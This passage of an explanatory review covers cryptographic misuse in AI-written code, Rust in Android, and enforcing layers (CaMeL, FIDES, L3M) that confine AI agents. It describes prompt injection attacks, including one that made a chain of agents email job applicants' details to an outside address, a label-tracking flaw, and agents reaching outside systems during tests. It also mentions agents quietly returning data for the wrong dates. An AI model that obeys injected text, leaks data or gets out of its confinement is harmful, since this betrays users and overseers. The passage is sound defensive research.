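c₁ ⊕ c₂ = m₁ ⊕ m₂

An eavesdropper can then learn how the two messages differ. The property proved for the handshake still holds, because the negotiated key remains secret.

The handshake proof guaranteed that k was secret. The encryption proof guaranteed that messages were private if k was secret and no nonce repeated under k. No proof established the second condition, because the model of the handshake did not cover when, or how often, a device installs the key. The rule for combining proofs therefore did not apply to WPA2 as a whole, just as it did not apply to the payment monitor that ignored currencies.

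Formal methods could handle the missing condition once someone thought to include it in the model. In 2018, new variants of the attack got around the first countermeasures. Researchers then built a formal model of WPA2 in which nonces could repeat. The model exhibited the attacks when they left out the countermeasures, and they proved that certain improved countermeasures were enough to keep the session keys secret.

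### Cryptographic code written by AI

Cryptographic misuse remains common in recent software. *A Measurement Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Embodied AI Mobile Applications* (2026) reports 12,975 cases in 507 phone apps for robots and other AI systems with physical bodies. The average is about 26 per app, but a small group of apps contributed a disproportionate share.

Language models now write much of this kind of code. *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes* (Lu, Spero and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on Java's standard security libraries, which are trusted but not verified. The test used twelve tasks, such as encrypting data or checking a certificate, each worded in three ways. Under each of eleven conditions, each model wrote 30 programs for every wording, a total of 1,080 per model per condition. A program counted as valid if it compiled and used the required library.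 Software and a human reviewer then checked the valid programs for thirteen known kinds of misuse.

When given only the task description, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced misuses in 36.6% of its valid programs, compared with 58.5% for Llama 3.3, an older open model from Meta. An instruction to write secure, modern code reduced the rate by 18.9 percentage points for GPT-5.5 but by only 5.2 points for Llama. The 2024 study that introduced these tasks found misuse in about 70% of ChatGPT's programs. Newer models may therefore be better, although the studies' test conditions differed.

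The averages combine tasks with very different results. Neither model made a detected mistake in asymmetric encryption or digital signatures, but Llama made one in every valid program that turned a password into a key or checked a certificate. Lu and colleagues suggest that models fail when a task requires several security decisions that its description doesn't mention. To turn a password into a key, for example, a program must choose a random value called a salt, repeat the calculation enough times and handle the password safely. If a model made each of five independent decisions correctly 90% of the time, it would get all five right only 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

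Each model had one attempt and could not run its code, and GPT-5.5 had its reasoning turned off. These rates therefore describe first drafts, and a coding agent that tests and revises its work may do better. But ordinary tests might not expose the mistakes, because a program with a predictable key still encrypts and decrypts correctly.

Another approach is to change the model while it writes. *Many Repairs, One Direction* (2026) describes 48,000 pairs of programs that do the same job, one with a cryptographic mistake and one without. The researchers recorded a model's internal activations for each program in a pair and subtracted one from the other:

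v = h(secure program) − h(program with the mistake)

They then extracted a direction that many of these differences shared and added it to the model's activations as it generated code. Across five models, this raised the rate of secure code by 5 to 15 percentage points. This is a useful improvement, but it does not rule out misuse.

### Android and memory-safe languages

A programming language can rule out some mistakes. In C and C++, a program can write past the end of a block of memory or use memory it has already freed, and attackers often exploit such errors to take control. Rust prevents these errors mainly through rules about which part of a program may use a piece of memory at a given time. The compiler rejects programs that break the rules, and the running program checks that each position it reads in a list is within the list. Rust's compiler is trusted but not formally verified,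 so Rust's guarantee differs in kind from seL4's.

Google has used Rust for new parts of Android since 2021. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that memory-safety errors fell below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time in 2025. They had made up more than 70% in 2019. Their number also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), so the share did not fall only because other kinds of vulnerability increased. Google published the 2025 figure about two months before the end of the year and expected it to change little.

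Vander Stoep also compares the languages directly. Android contained about 5 million lines of Rust, in which Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability, or 0.2 per million lines. Google's historical figure for C and C++ was about 1,000 per million. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, even though one case is very little data. If such flaws occur independently, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the Rust figure is only about 1.1 per million lines, some 900 times below the figure for C and C++.

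However, Google was evaluating its own decision to use Rust, and it did not assign components to languages at random. The Rust code is also newer, so researchers and attackers have had less time to find its flaws. If they have found only one in ten so far, the true figure would be 2 per million lines, still 500 times lower than for C and C++. The code's age could therefore exaggerate the gap, but it could explain the whole gap only if a very large number of flaws were still undiscovered. The fall since 2019 is harder to attribute to Rust alone, because Google also improved Android's other defences.

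Rust also makes an exception for code that programmers mark "unsafe", which can perform some operations that the compiler cannot check, such as those needed to control hardware. Programmers must ensure for themselves that these operations are safe. About 4% of Android's Rust code, or roughly 200,000 lines, is unsafe in this sense. If those lines were as error-prone as Google's older C and C++ code, they would contain about 200 memory-safety vulnerabilities. Vander Stoep suggests that unsafe code gets closer review from programmers and that most of Rust's checks still apply within it.

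The one potential vulnerability was a buffer overflow in unsafe code in CrabbyAVIF, a library for reading images. Google fixed it before any public release. Android's memory allocator, which places inaccessible pages around large blocks of memory, would have turned an attempted attack into a crash. Many devices use this allocator, but Google did not yet require it on all of them.

Much of the software in a phone is also outside Android's Rust code. In March 2026, Google warned that attackers might already be exploiting a memory-corruption flaw in more than 200 Qualcomm chipset models (Computer Weekly, *Zero-day in Android phone chips under active attack*, 2026). A phone's modem also has its own large body of C and C++ code. *Google adds Rust to Pixel 10 modem to block attacks* (Jacobs) describes how Google put a 371-kilobyte Rust component in front of part of the Pixel 10's modem software,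 which is tens of megabytes in size. The component safely reads incoming messages of one exposed type, but most of the older code remains in place.

### Guarantees by construction and by correct use

Memory safety in Rust spread to millions of lines of code, while the protection that cryptographic libraries offer often failed to reach the programs that called them. Let φ be a security property and p a program built on the layer. A guarantee by construction has the form

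for every program p that the layer accepts, φ(p)

while a guarantee by correct use has the form

for every program p, if U(p), then φ(p)

where U(p) means that the program uses the layer correctly. A proof about a library can establish the second statement without revealing how many programs satisfy U. In the Android survey, only 12% of apps passed every check for correct use.

A compiler can check one requirement in a line of code without checking another. Elsayed, Fulton and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code*, asked three older language models to write 240 encryption programs using two trusted Rust libraries. The compiler rejects any program whose key or nonce has the wrong length, but it does not check that the program uses each nonce only once. Of the 56 programs that compiled, 57% contained at least one weakness, and the weaknesses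 included reused nonces.

That percentage includes some lesser faults, such as code that crashes when decryption fails. But the experiment also shows that knowing a rule can do little to help a model follow it. In one condition, the models were first asked to name the encryption method's most critical security requirement. Elsayed and colleagues report that models that answered correctly still failed to write secure code that compiled.

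GPT-5.5's results don't fit the distinction well. Lu and colleagues gave the model short descriptions of known mistakes and how to avoid them, and found no misuse in any of its 1,016 valid programs. Correct use depended entirely on the model, yet on this test it did as well as a guarantee by construction would have. Even before it received this advice, it had handled digital signatures without a detected mistake. Guarantees that depend on correct use can evidently carry over very well when the user is competent and knows the rules.

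The 1,016 successes are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because the programs were not independent. The model wrote up to 30 for each of only 36 task descriptions. If n independent trials contain no misuse, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. That limit is 0.3% if each program counts as a trial, but about 8% if each description does. The advice also covered the same kinds of mistake that the reviewers looked for, so the test provides little evidence about other kinds.

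Llama 3.3 received descriptions from the same collection and still misused the libraries in 29.5% of its valid programs. Anyone who relies on models to use the libraries correctly therefore has to test each new model, while Rust's compiler applies the same checks to code from either model. However, a compiler may reject useful programs. Only 23% of the programs in the Rust encryption study compiled, although many of the others failed because the models had invented library functions.

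Designers can sometimes turn one kind of guarantee into the other. For example, a library could generate a fresh nonce for every message instead of accepting one from the caller. The caller could then no longer reuse a nonce by mistake, although the library would still need a good source of random numbers. Not every property can be handled this way. A library cannot check whether a program has given it all the data that should be secret, as the 79 cases of missing encryption illustrate.

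The same limit can also be a guarantee by construction for one party and depend on correct use by another. On seL4, the invoice agent cannot exceed the firm's daily payment limit, provided the engineer has configured the access rights correctly. If the firm later asks an AI agent to write that configuration, the limit depends on that agent's work unless someone checks the configuration before the system starts.

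## Trials of AI agents confined by enforcing layers

Researchers have built layers that check a language model's actions while it works, unlike Rust's compiler, which checks a program before it runs. They have tested these layers, measuring how many attacks the layers stop and how much useful work they prevent. Most of the trials use one kind of attack, prompt injection.

### Prompt injection and AgentDojo

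A prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. In a direct injection, the attacker types the text to the model. In an indirect one, the attacker hides it in an email, web page or file that an agent will read. Both kinds work because the model receives instructions and data as a single stream of text. A false invoice differs slightly because it can deceive an agent with wrong data and contain no instructions.

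Most of these trials use the benchmark introduced in *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It simulates an office workspace, a Slack messaging account, a travel agency and an online bank. Each setting has ordinary tasks for the agent and goals for an attacker. In the bank, for example, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, while the attacker injects an instruction to send them as much money as possible. Ordinary code then inspects the simulated accounts to check whether the user and the attacker got what they wanted, because the injected text might also fool a language model acting as judge.

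The first version had 97 user tasks and paired each one with every attacker's goal in the same setting. The number of tests was therefore

40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629

In 2024, models completed fewer than 66% of the tasks when nobody attacked them. Attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents in fewer than 25% of tests, and a separate detector reduced this to 8%. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, because a weak model that accepted an injected instruction often failed to carry it out.

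Debenedetti and colleagues warn that it is easy to build a defence that stops a particular attack but fails against an attacker who adapts to it. A perfect score on a fixed set of attacks is therefore not enough reason to trust a defence, and the designers of enforcing layers try to provide a further reason.

### How CaMeL works

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and others introduced in 2025, gives planning and reading to two separate models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

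1. A planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. It stores their results in variables, and the planning model does not see the contents.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, it calls a quarantined model. This model has no tools and returns a value in a fixed format, such as a name or an amount.
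4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. It also tracks which values were computed from which others.
5. Before each tool call, a policy inspects the tool, its arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call. Each policy is a Python function.

CaMeL's designers call the labels "capabilities", but they are records about data, unlike the unforgeable tokens that seL4 uses.

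### The invoice agent under CaMeL

Suppose that an employee asks the firm's agent to pay the latest invoice from Northway Paper. The planning model might write this program, in which the second line calls the quarantined model:

email = latestInvoice("Northway Paper")

account, amount = extract(email)

pay(account, amount)

An instruction hidden in the email to forward the firm's mailbox to a stranger fails, because the planning model wrote the program without seeing the email and the program has no forwarding step. The quarantined model reads the instruction but has no tools to carry it out. This protection works even if the firm has written no policies. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls it control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can select between branches already in the program but cannot add steps.

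Branches in the program give an attacker some influence. If the program pays overdue invoices immediately and holds all others for approval, a fraudster can avoid the approval step by writing "overdue" on an invoice.

A fraudster could also pose as the supplier and announce a new bank account. The program's steps would then be right but the account number would be wrong, so only a policy could stop the payment. Nikolaou and colleagues give a policy that allows a payment only if neither the recipient nor the amount comes from an untrusted source. This stops the fraud but also blocks every honest invoice that arrives by email. The engineers could solve this by having the program take the account from the firm's supplier list and the amount from the purchase order. An invoice for goods nobody ordered would then have no purchase order to supply an amount.

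The guarantee does not cover the accuracy of the weekly summary for the accountant. If an email falsely states that the owner has already checked a supplier, the quarantined model could repeat this in the summary, even though the program followed its planned steps and the accountant is allowed to read the result. The labels mark part of the summary as coming from outside email, but they do not show whether it is true. A policy could block any summary based on such email, but the firm would then get no summary.

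CaMeL also relies on its planning model. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) counts the user, the planning model and the tools' code as trusted, and attributes the same assumption to CaMeL. A malicious planning model could write an attacker's account number directly into the program, where it would look like trusted data. The proofs for seL4 and the PocketFlow framework do not depend on the model in this way, because they hold for any model output.

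### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

In its original trial, CaMeL stopped nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks while completing a comparable number of tasks, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). Peters-Gill and colleagues ran a more detailed trial in 2026. They adapted AgentDojo to teams of agents, in which an orchestrator receives the user's request and delegates parts of it to specialists in areas such as email and calendars. They ran the same tests with and without CaMeL in every agent. They switched on no policies, so CaMeL protected the agents only by separating planning from reading.

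Their version of the benchmark adds attacker goals for the office workspace, which raises the number of tests to 949 per model. Its rates are therefore not directly comparable with those from 2024.

| Model | Tasks completed, no attack and no layer | Successful attacks, no layer | Successful attacks, CaMeL in every agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
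| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

For GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, CaMeL cut successful attacks by more than 98%. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any layer, so the test could not show a benefit for that model. GPT-5.5 may still be vulnerable to other attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which attackers succeeded against every leading model tested. Flash Lite's low rate of successful attacks probably reflects limited ability more than resistance, since it also completed few of the ordinary tasks.

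They measured how much CaMeL reduced the agents' useful work on AssetOpsBench, a set of tasks about managing industrial equipment. They removed 29 impossible tasks, leaving 112. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. A language model judged whether the agents had succeeded, so these figures are less reliable than those from AgentDojo's automatic checks.

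Most of the failures occurred because the planning model had to commit to a program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that finds something unexpected can call another tool, but an agent under CaMeL can follow only the branches its program already contains. In several cases, a specialist that could not find data for the requested dates returned data for nearby dates, and the orchestrator's program continued without detecting the substitution. The researchers also had to document the format of every tool's output, because the planning model could not inspect the outputs to work out their structure.

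Policies can also block legitimate tasks. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with its policies on AgentDojo's 97 tasks, using Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks. CaMeL completed 49 tasks and blocked at least 17 others, including 6 of the 16 banking tasks. They did not run the tasks without an enforcing layer, so it is unknown how many more the model would have completed without CaMeL. At least 22 tasks failed because the model's plan did not do what the user had asked. A stronger model might have avoided these failures.

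### Instructions passed between agents

The few attacks that succeeded against CaMeL in the trial with teams of agents all had the same cause. CaMeL's protection depends on an agent's instructions coming from a trusted user. In a team, the orchestrator takes the user's place in instructing each specialist agent, and it may build those instructions from untrusted data.

Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that an injected instruction can take effect when one agent protected by CaMeL passes it to another. They asked a team of three such agents, all running GPT-5.2, to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. A database record contained an instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address. The database agent and the orchestrator handled the record as untrusted data and followed their original programs. But the orchestrator's message to the notification agent contained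 the summary with the injected instruction. The notification agent's planning model treated the message as a request from its user and added a step that sent the email.

The assume-guarantee rule explains the failure. Each agent guarantees control-flow integrity if its instructions are trusted, but no agent guarantees that the instructions it sends to others are free of untrusted data. A policy based on data sources might not have helped, because the notification agent's planning model had copied the applicants' details into its own program, where they would look trusted.

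Peters-Gill and colleagues then prove that the problem is general. Suppose that agent A has a tool that returns untrusted text:

1. If A can delegate to agent B, some request will make A call the tool and include the result in its instructions to B.
2. If A instead works for a parent agent, some request will make the parent obtain the tool's result through A and then include it in a second instruction to A.
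3. In both cases an agent plans from untrusted text, so the team as a whole lacks control-flow integrity.

The proof assumes that agents are flexible enough to receive such requests. It shows that some requests are exploitable but does not give the proportion, which was small in the trial.

Their solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction and data from tools. The receiving agent's planning model sees only the instruction, and the data travels in variables that the model cannot read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. With this change, none of the 949 attacks succeeded against any of the five models. On AssetOpsBench, it reduced the completion rate by a further 3.2 points on average, and by 0.85 points for the two strongest models. The design covers teams in which each agent has one parent. It does not cover agents that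 share memory or communicate as equals, which the researchers leave to future work.

### Labels without a fixed plan

In Microsoft's FIDES, the model works in the usual loop, choosing one action and learning its result before choosing the next, rather than committing to a whole program in advance. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how FIDES attaches two labels to everything the agent handles, one for whether it is trusted and one for who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result is trusted only if every part is trusted, and only people who may read every part may read the result.

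For the invoice agent, suppose that the owner and the accountant may read the ledger, while the owner and a clerk may read a certain email. The readers of a summary based on both would be

{owner, accountant} ∩ {owner, clerk} = {owner}

A policy that allows data to go only to its permitted readers would stop the agent from sending this summary to the accountant. Label tracking can protect secrets this way, but the firm would have to choose the permitted readers carefully, or the policy would block many ordinary messages.

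Once a model has read untrusted text, everything it does next is untrusted too, and a strict policy will block any important action. FIDES therefore hides a result in a variable if showing it to the model would restrict what the agent can do. A quarantined model can extract particular facts from the hidden result in a fixed format.

With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, but practical attacks succeeded when policy checks were off. CaMeL's fixed program, by contrast, gives some protection without any policy. Hiding results also preserved useful work. With policies on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic agent loop with GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. With policies off, its extra machinery reduced completed tasks by 6.3%. These results come from older models and use a different baseline from the CaMeL trials, so they do not establish which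 system preserves more useful work.

Progent, a 2025 system by Shi and colleagues, controls tools by restricting permissions. According to Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026), in *L3M*, it narrows its policies monotonically, meaning that each change can only remove permissions. If Aₜ is the set of allowed actions at time t, then

Aₜ₊₁ ⊆ Aₜ

so an action that the policy forbids stays forbidden. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* counts this as an advantage of explicit policies, because a developer can tighten one without reopening an old gap. But the initial policy must already include every permission that the task will need.

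### Checking a plan before it runs

Because CaMeL's program is fixed, a tool can also check the whole program in advance to see whether every path includes a step that must eventually happen. A run-time monitor can't enforce this kind of requirement.

CaMeLoT, the system that Nikolaou and colleagues built on top of CaMeL, does this. It translates the program into a finite set of states, one for each point in the program, and labels them with the tools called and the sources of the data. A model checker, which is a program that explores every path through such a set of states, then tests each path against the rules. The firm could require every payment to be followed by an entry in the ledger:

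on every path, pay ⇒ eventually record

If a path breaks the rule, CaMeLoT gives that path to the planning model as a counterexample and prompts it for a better program. No tool runs until the program passes.

Nikolaou and colleagues tested seven rules for an agent that handles security alerts, such as a requirement to resolve or escalate every ticket it opens. They wrote one unsafe plan for each rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. They deliberately chose rules that CaMeL can't easily express, so the result shows that CaMeLoT can enforce a wider range of rules, not how often it would catch real mistakes.

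The guarantee covers the plan, not its outcome. If the ledger is offline when the program reaches the recording step, the payment goes out without an entry. Some facts, such as who can read a shared file, are known only at run time. CaMeLoT could fully reproduce 22 of CaMeL's 28 security policies for AgentDojo and left the rest to CaMeL. It completed 51 of the 97 ordinary tasks, two more than CaMeL.

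### Proofs about the layers themselves

CaMeL's protection follows from its design if the interpreter works as intended, but CaMeL has not been formally verified, which its designers named as a limitation. Peters-Gill and colleagues report a flaw that Garby, Gordon and Sands found in how the interpreter tracks data. Suppose a program sets a variable to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if an email contains the word "urgent". If the word is absent, the variable stays "no" and may keep its trusted label, even though the email determined its value. Multi-CaMeL has the same flaw because it extends the same interpreter. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends replacing the restricted Python with a language designed for security.

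In Costa and colleagues' mathematical account, label tracking can enforce safety properties and a limited form of secrecy. It can prevent secret data from being copied into an output, but an observer could still infer information about that data from the agent's choice of action.

Garby, Gordon and Sands go further with LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. Eisenach and colleagues report that the three proved noninterference for this language in Lean and run agents on the verified interpreter. Noninterference here means that changing untrusted data cannot alter the probabilities of what an observer sees, except by affecting whether the program finishes. This would rule out the fraudster's trick of writing "overdue". But the firm wants some invoice data to affect its payments, so it would have to allow exceptions. LLMbda also models tools inside the language, and the proof does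 not show that real tools behave like these models.

L3M, the system that Eisenach and colleagues built at Amazon, starts from the opposite assumption to CaMeL. They assume that an attacker has already taken control of the model and prove limits on what it can then do. L3M is a complete runtime for agents, written in Lean. It gives each agent tokens for the directories, Git branches and network hosts that the agent may use, and these are capabilities in seL4's sense. The machine-checked theorems include the following:

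- A file tool cannot name a path that climbs out of the agent's own directories.
- An agent that creates a helper cannot give it more authority than the agent itself has.
- Under the default settings, a reviewer always examines a call to any tool whose effects are neither reversible nor limited by a token.

Each theorem concerns one check in the running code, and Eisenach and colleagues state that no theorem covers a whole session. The theorem about paths, for example, covers only the text of a path, so unproved code has to catch symbolic links, which redirect one path to another. The trusted base also includes Lean's compiler, six small C files and the Linux kernel.

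Agents can extend L3M by writing Lean programs, which L3M accepts if they pass type checking and other tests. The published version uses Lean 4.32.0, two patch releases before the one that fixed the flaw in Lean's proof checker that let a malicious program prove false statements. L3M's other restrictions on these programs may make such an attack impossible, but no theorem covers the whole process of loading them.

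Eisenach and colleagues argue that no experiment could add to their theorems, and they report no trial with attackers. They are right about the theorems, but attacks could still test the trusted base, as the red team did with the Little Bird helicopter.

### What confinement costs a coding agent

In a test of how much work L3M's limits prevent, Claude Opus 5 attempted 37 command-line tasks from the Terminal-Bench benchmark three times each. With a command shell and no review, L3M solved 41.7% of the tasks at least once. Without the shell, when every remaining tool was either reversible or limited by a token, it solved 27.0%.

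Eisenach and colleagues conclude that the confined tools deliver about two thirds of what the shell does. The result is less favourable when individual attempts are counted, as successes fell from 34 to 18, about half. The sample is small, and 27.0% represents only ten tasks. Claude Code, with all its permission checks turned off, solved 59.5%. Eisenach and colleagues attribute its lead over their own system, L3M, to L3M's lack of tuning, which is plausible because L3M also trailed when it had a shell.

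### Who writes the policies

The layers differ in what they prove and in what they leave to people:

| Layer | What is proved | Planning model | Tested with injected instructions | Who sets the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Nothing machine-checked | Trusted | Yes | Developers, in Python |
| CaMeLoT | That each plan obeys the rules, by model checking | Trusted | Not in its AgentDojo trial | Developers, with optional help from a model |
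| FIDES | On paper, what label tracking can enforce | Trusted | Yes | Whoever configures the agent |
| L3M | Individual checks, in Lean | Untrusted | No | The person who grants the first agent its authority |

Peters-Gill and colleagues left CaMeL's policies off because any selection would have been arbitrary and affected the results. That is sensible in an experiment, but a firm has to choose its policies. L3M neither blocks nor warns a person who gives one agent both private source code and unrestricted network access.

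CaMeLoT can use a language model to draft rules from the user's request. The model fills in fixed forms such as "B only after A", and trusted code translates them into logic. This prevents malformed rules, but the model can still choose the wrong rule. These trials used rules that researchers had written for tasks they knew, so they provide little evidence about how well a firm's staff would write rules.

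A layer can also ask a person to approve whatever its policy does not clearly allow. Eisenach and colleagues cite a finding that users approve about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, which suggests that many people stop reading them. L3M therefore has a second model review risky calls and involves a person only if the two models still disagree, which happened in 2.4% of reviewed calls. Review roughly doubled the number of model calls per successful attempt and made no clear difference to the success rate. The reviewing model has no guarantee of its own, so L3M relies on the tokens to set the actual limits.

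### Protections in popular agent software

Most of these enforcing layers are research systems. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined four popular agent runtimes under realistic attacks and found that their protections failed in practice. It also compared operating-system defences with what agents need, and found that some defences carry over directly and others need changes, while certain agent capabilities remain insecure by design. Operating-system techniques fixed some of the flaws found. These results concern ordinary software protections, so they support the case for better isolation but don't show what a formal proof would add.

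Agents under test in 2026 also reached outside systems through misconfigured environments. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes these incidents but does not mention a formally verified layer among the protections that failed, so its account is evidence about incomplete isolation, not about the reliability of proofs.
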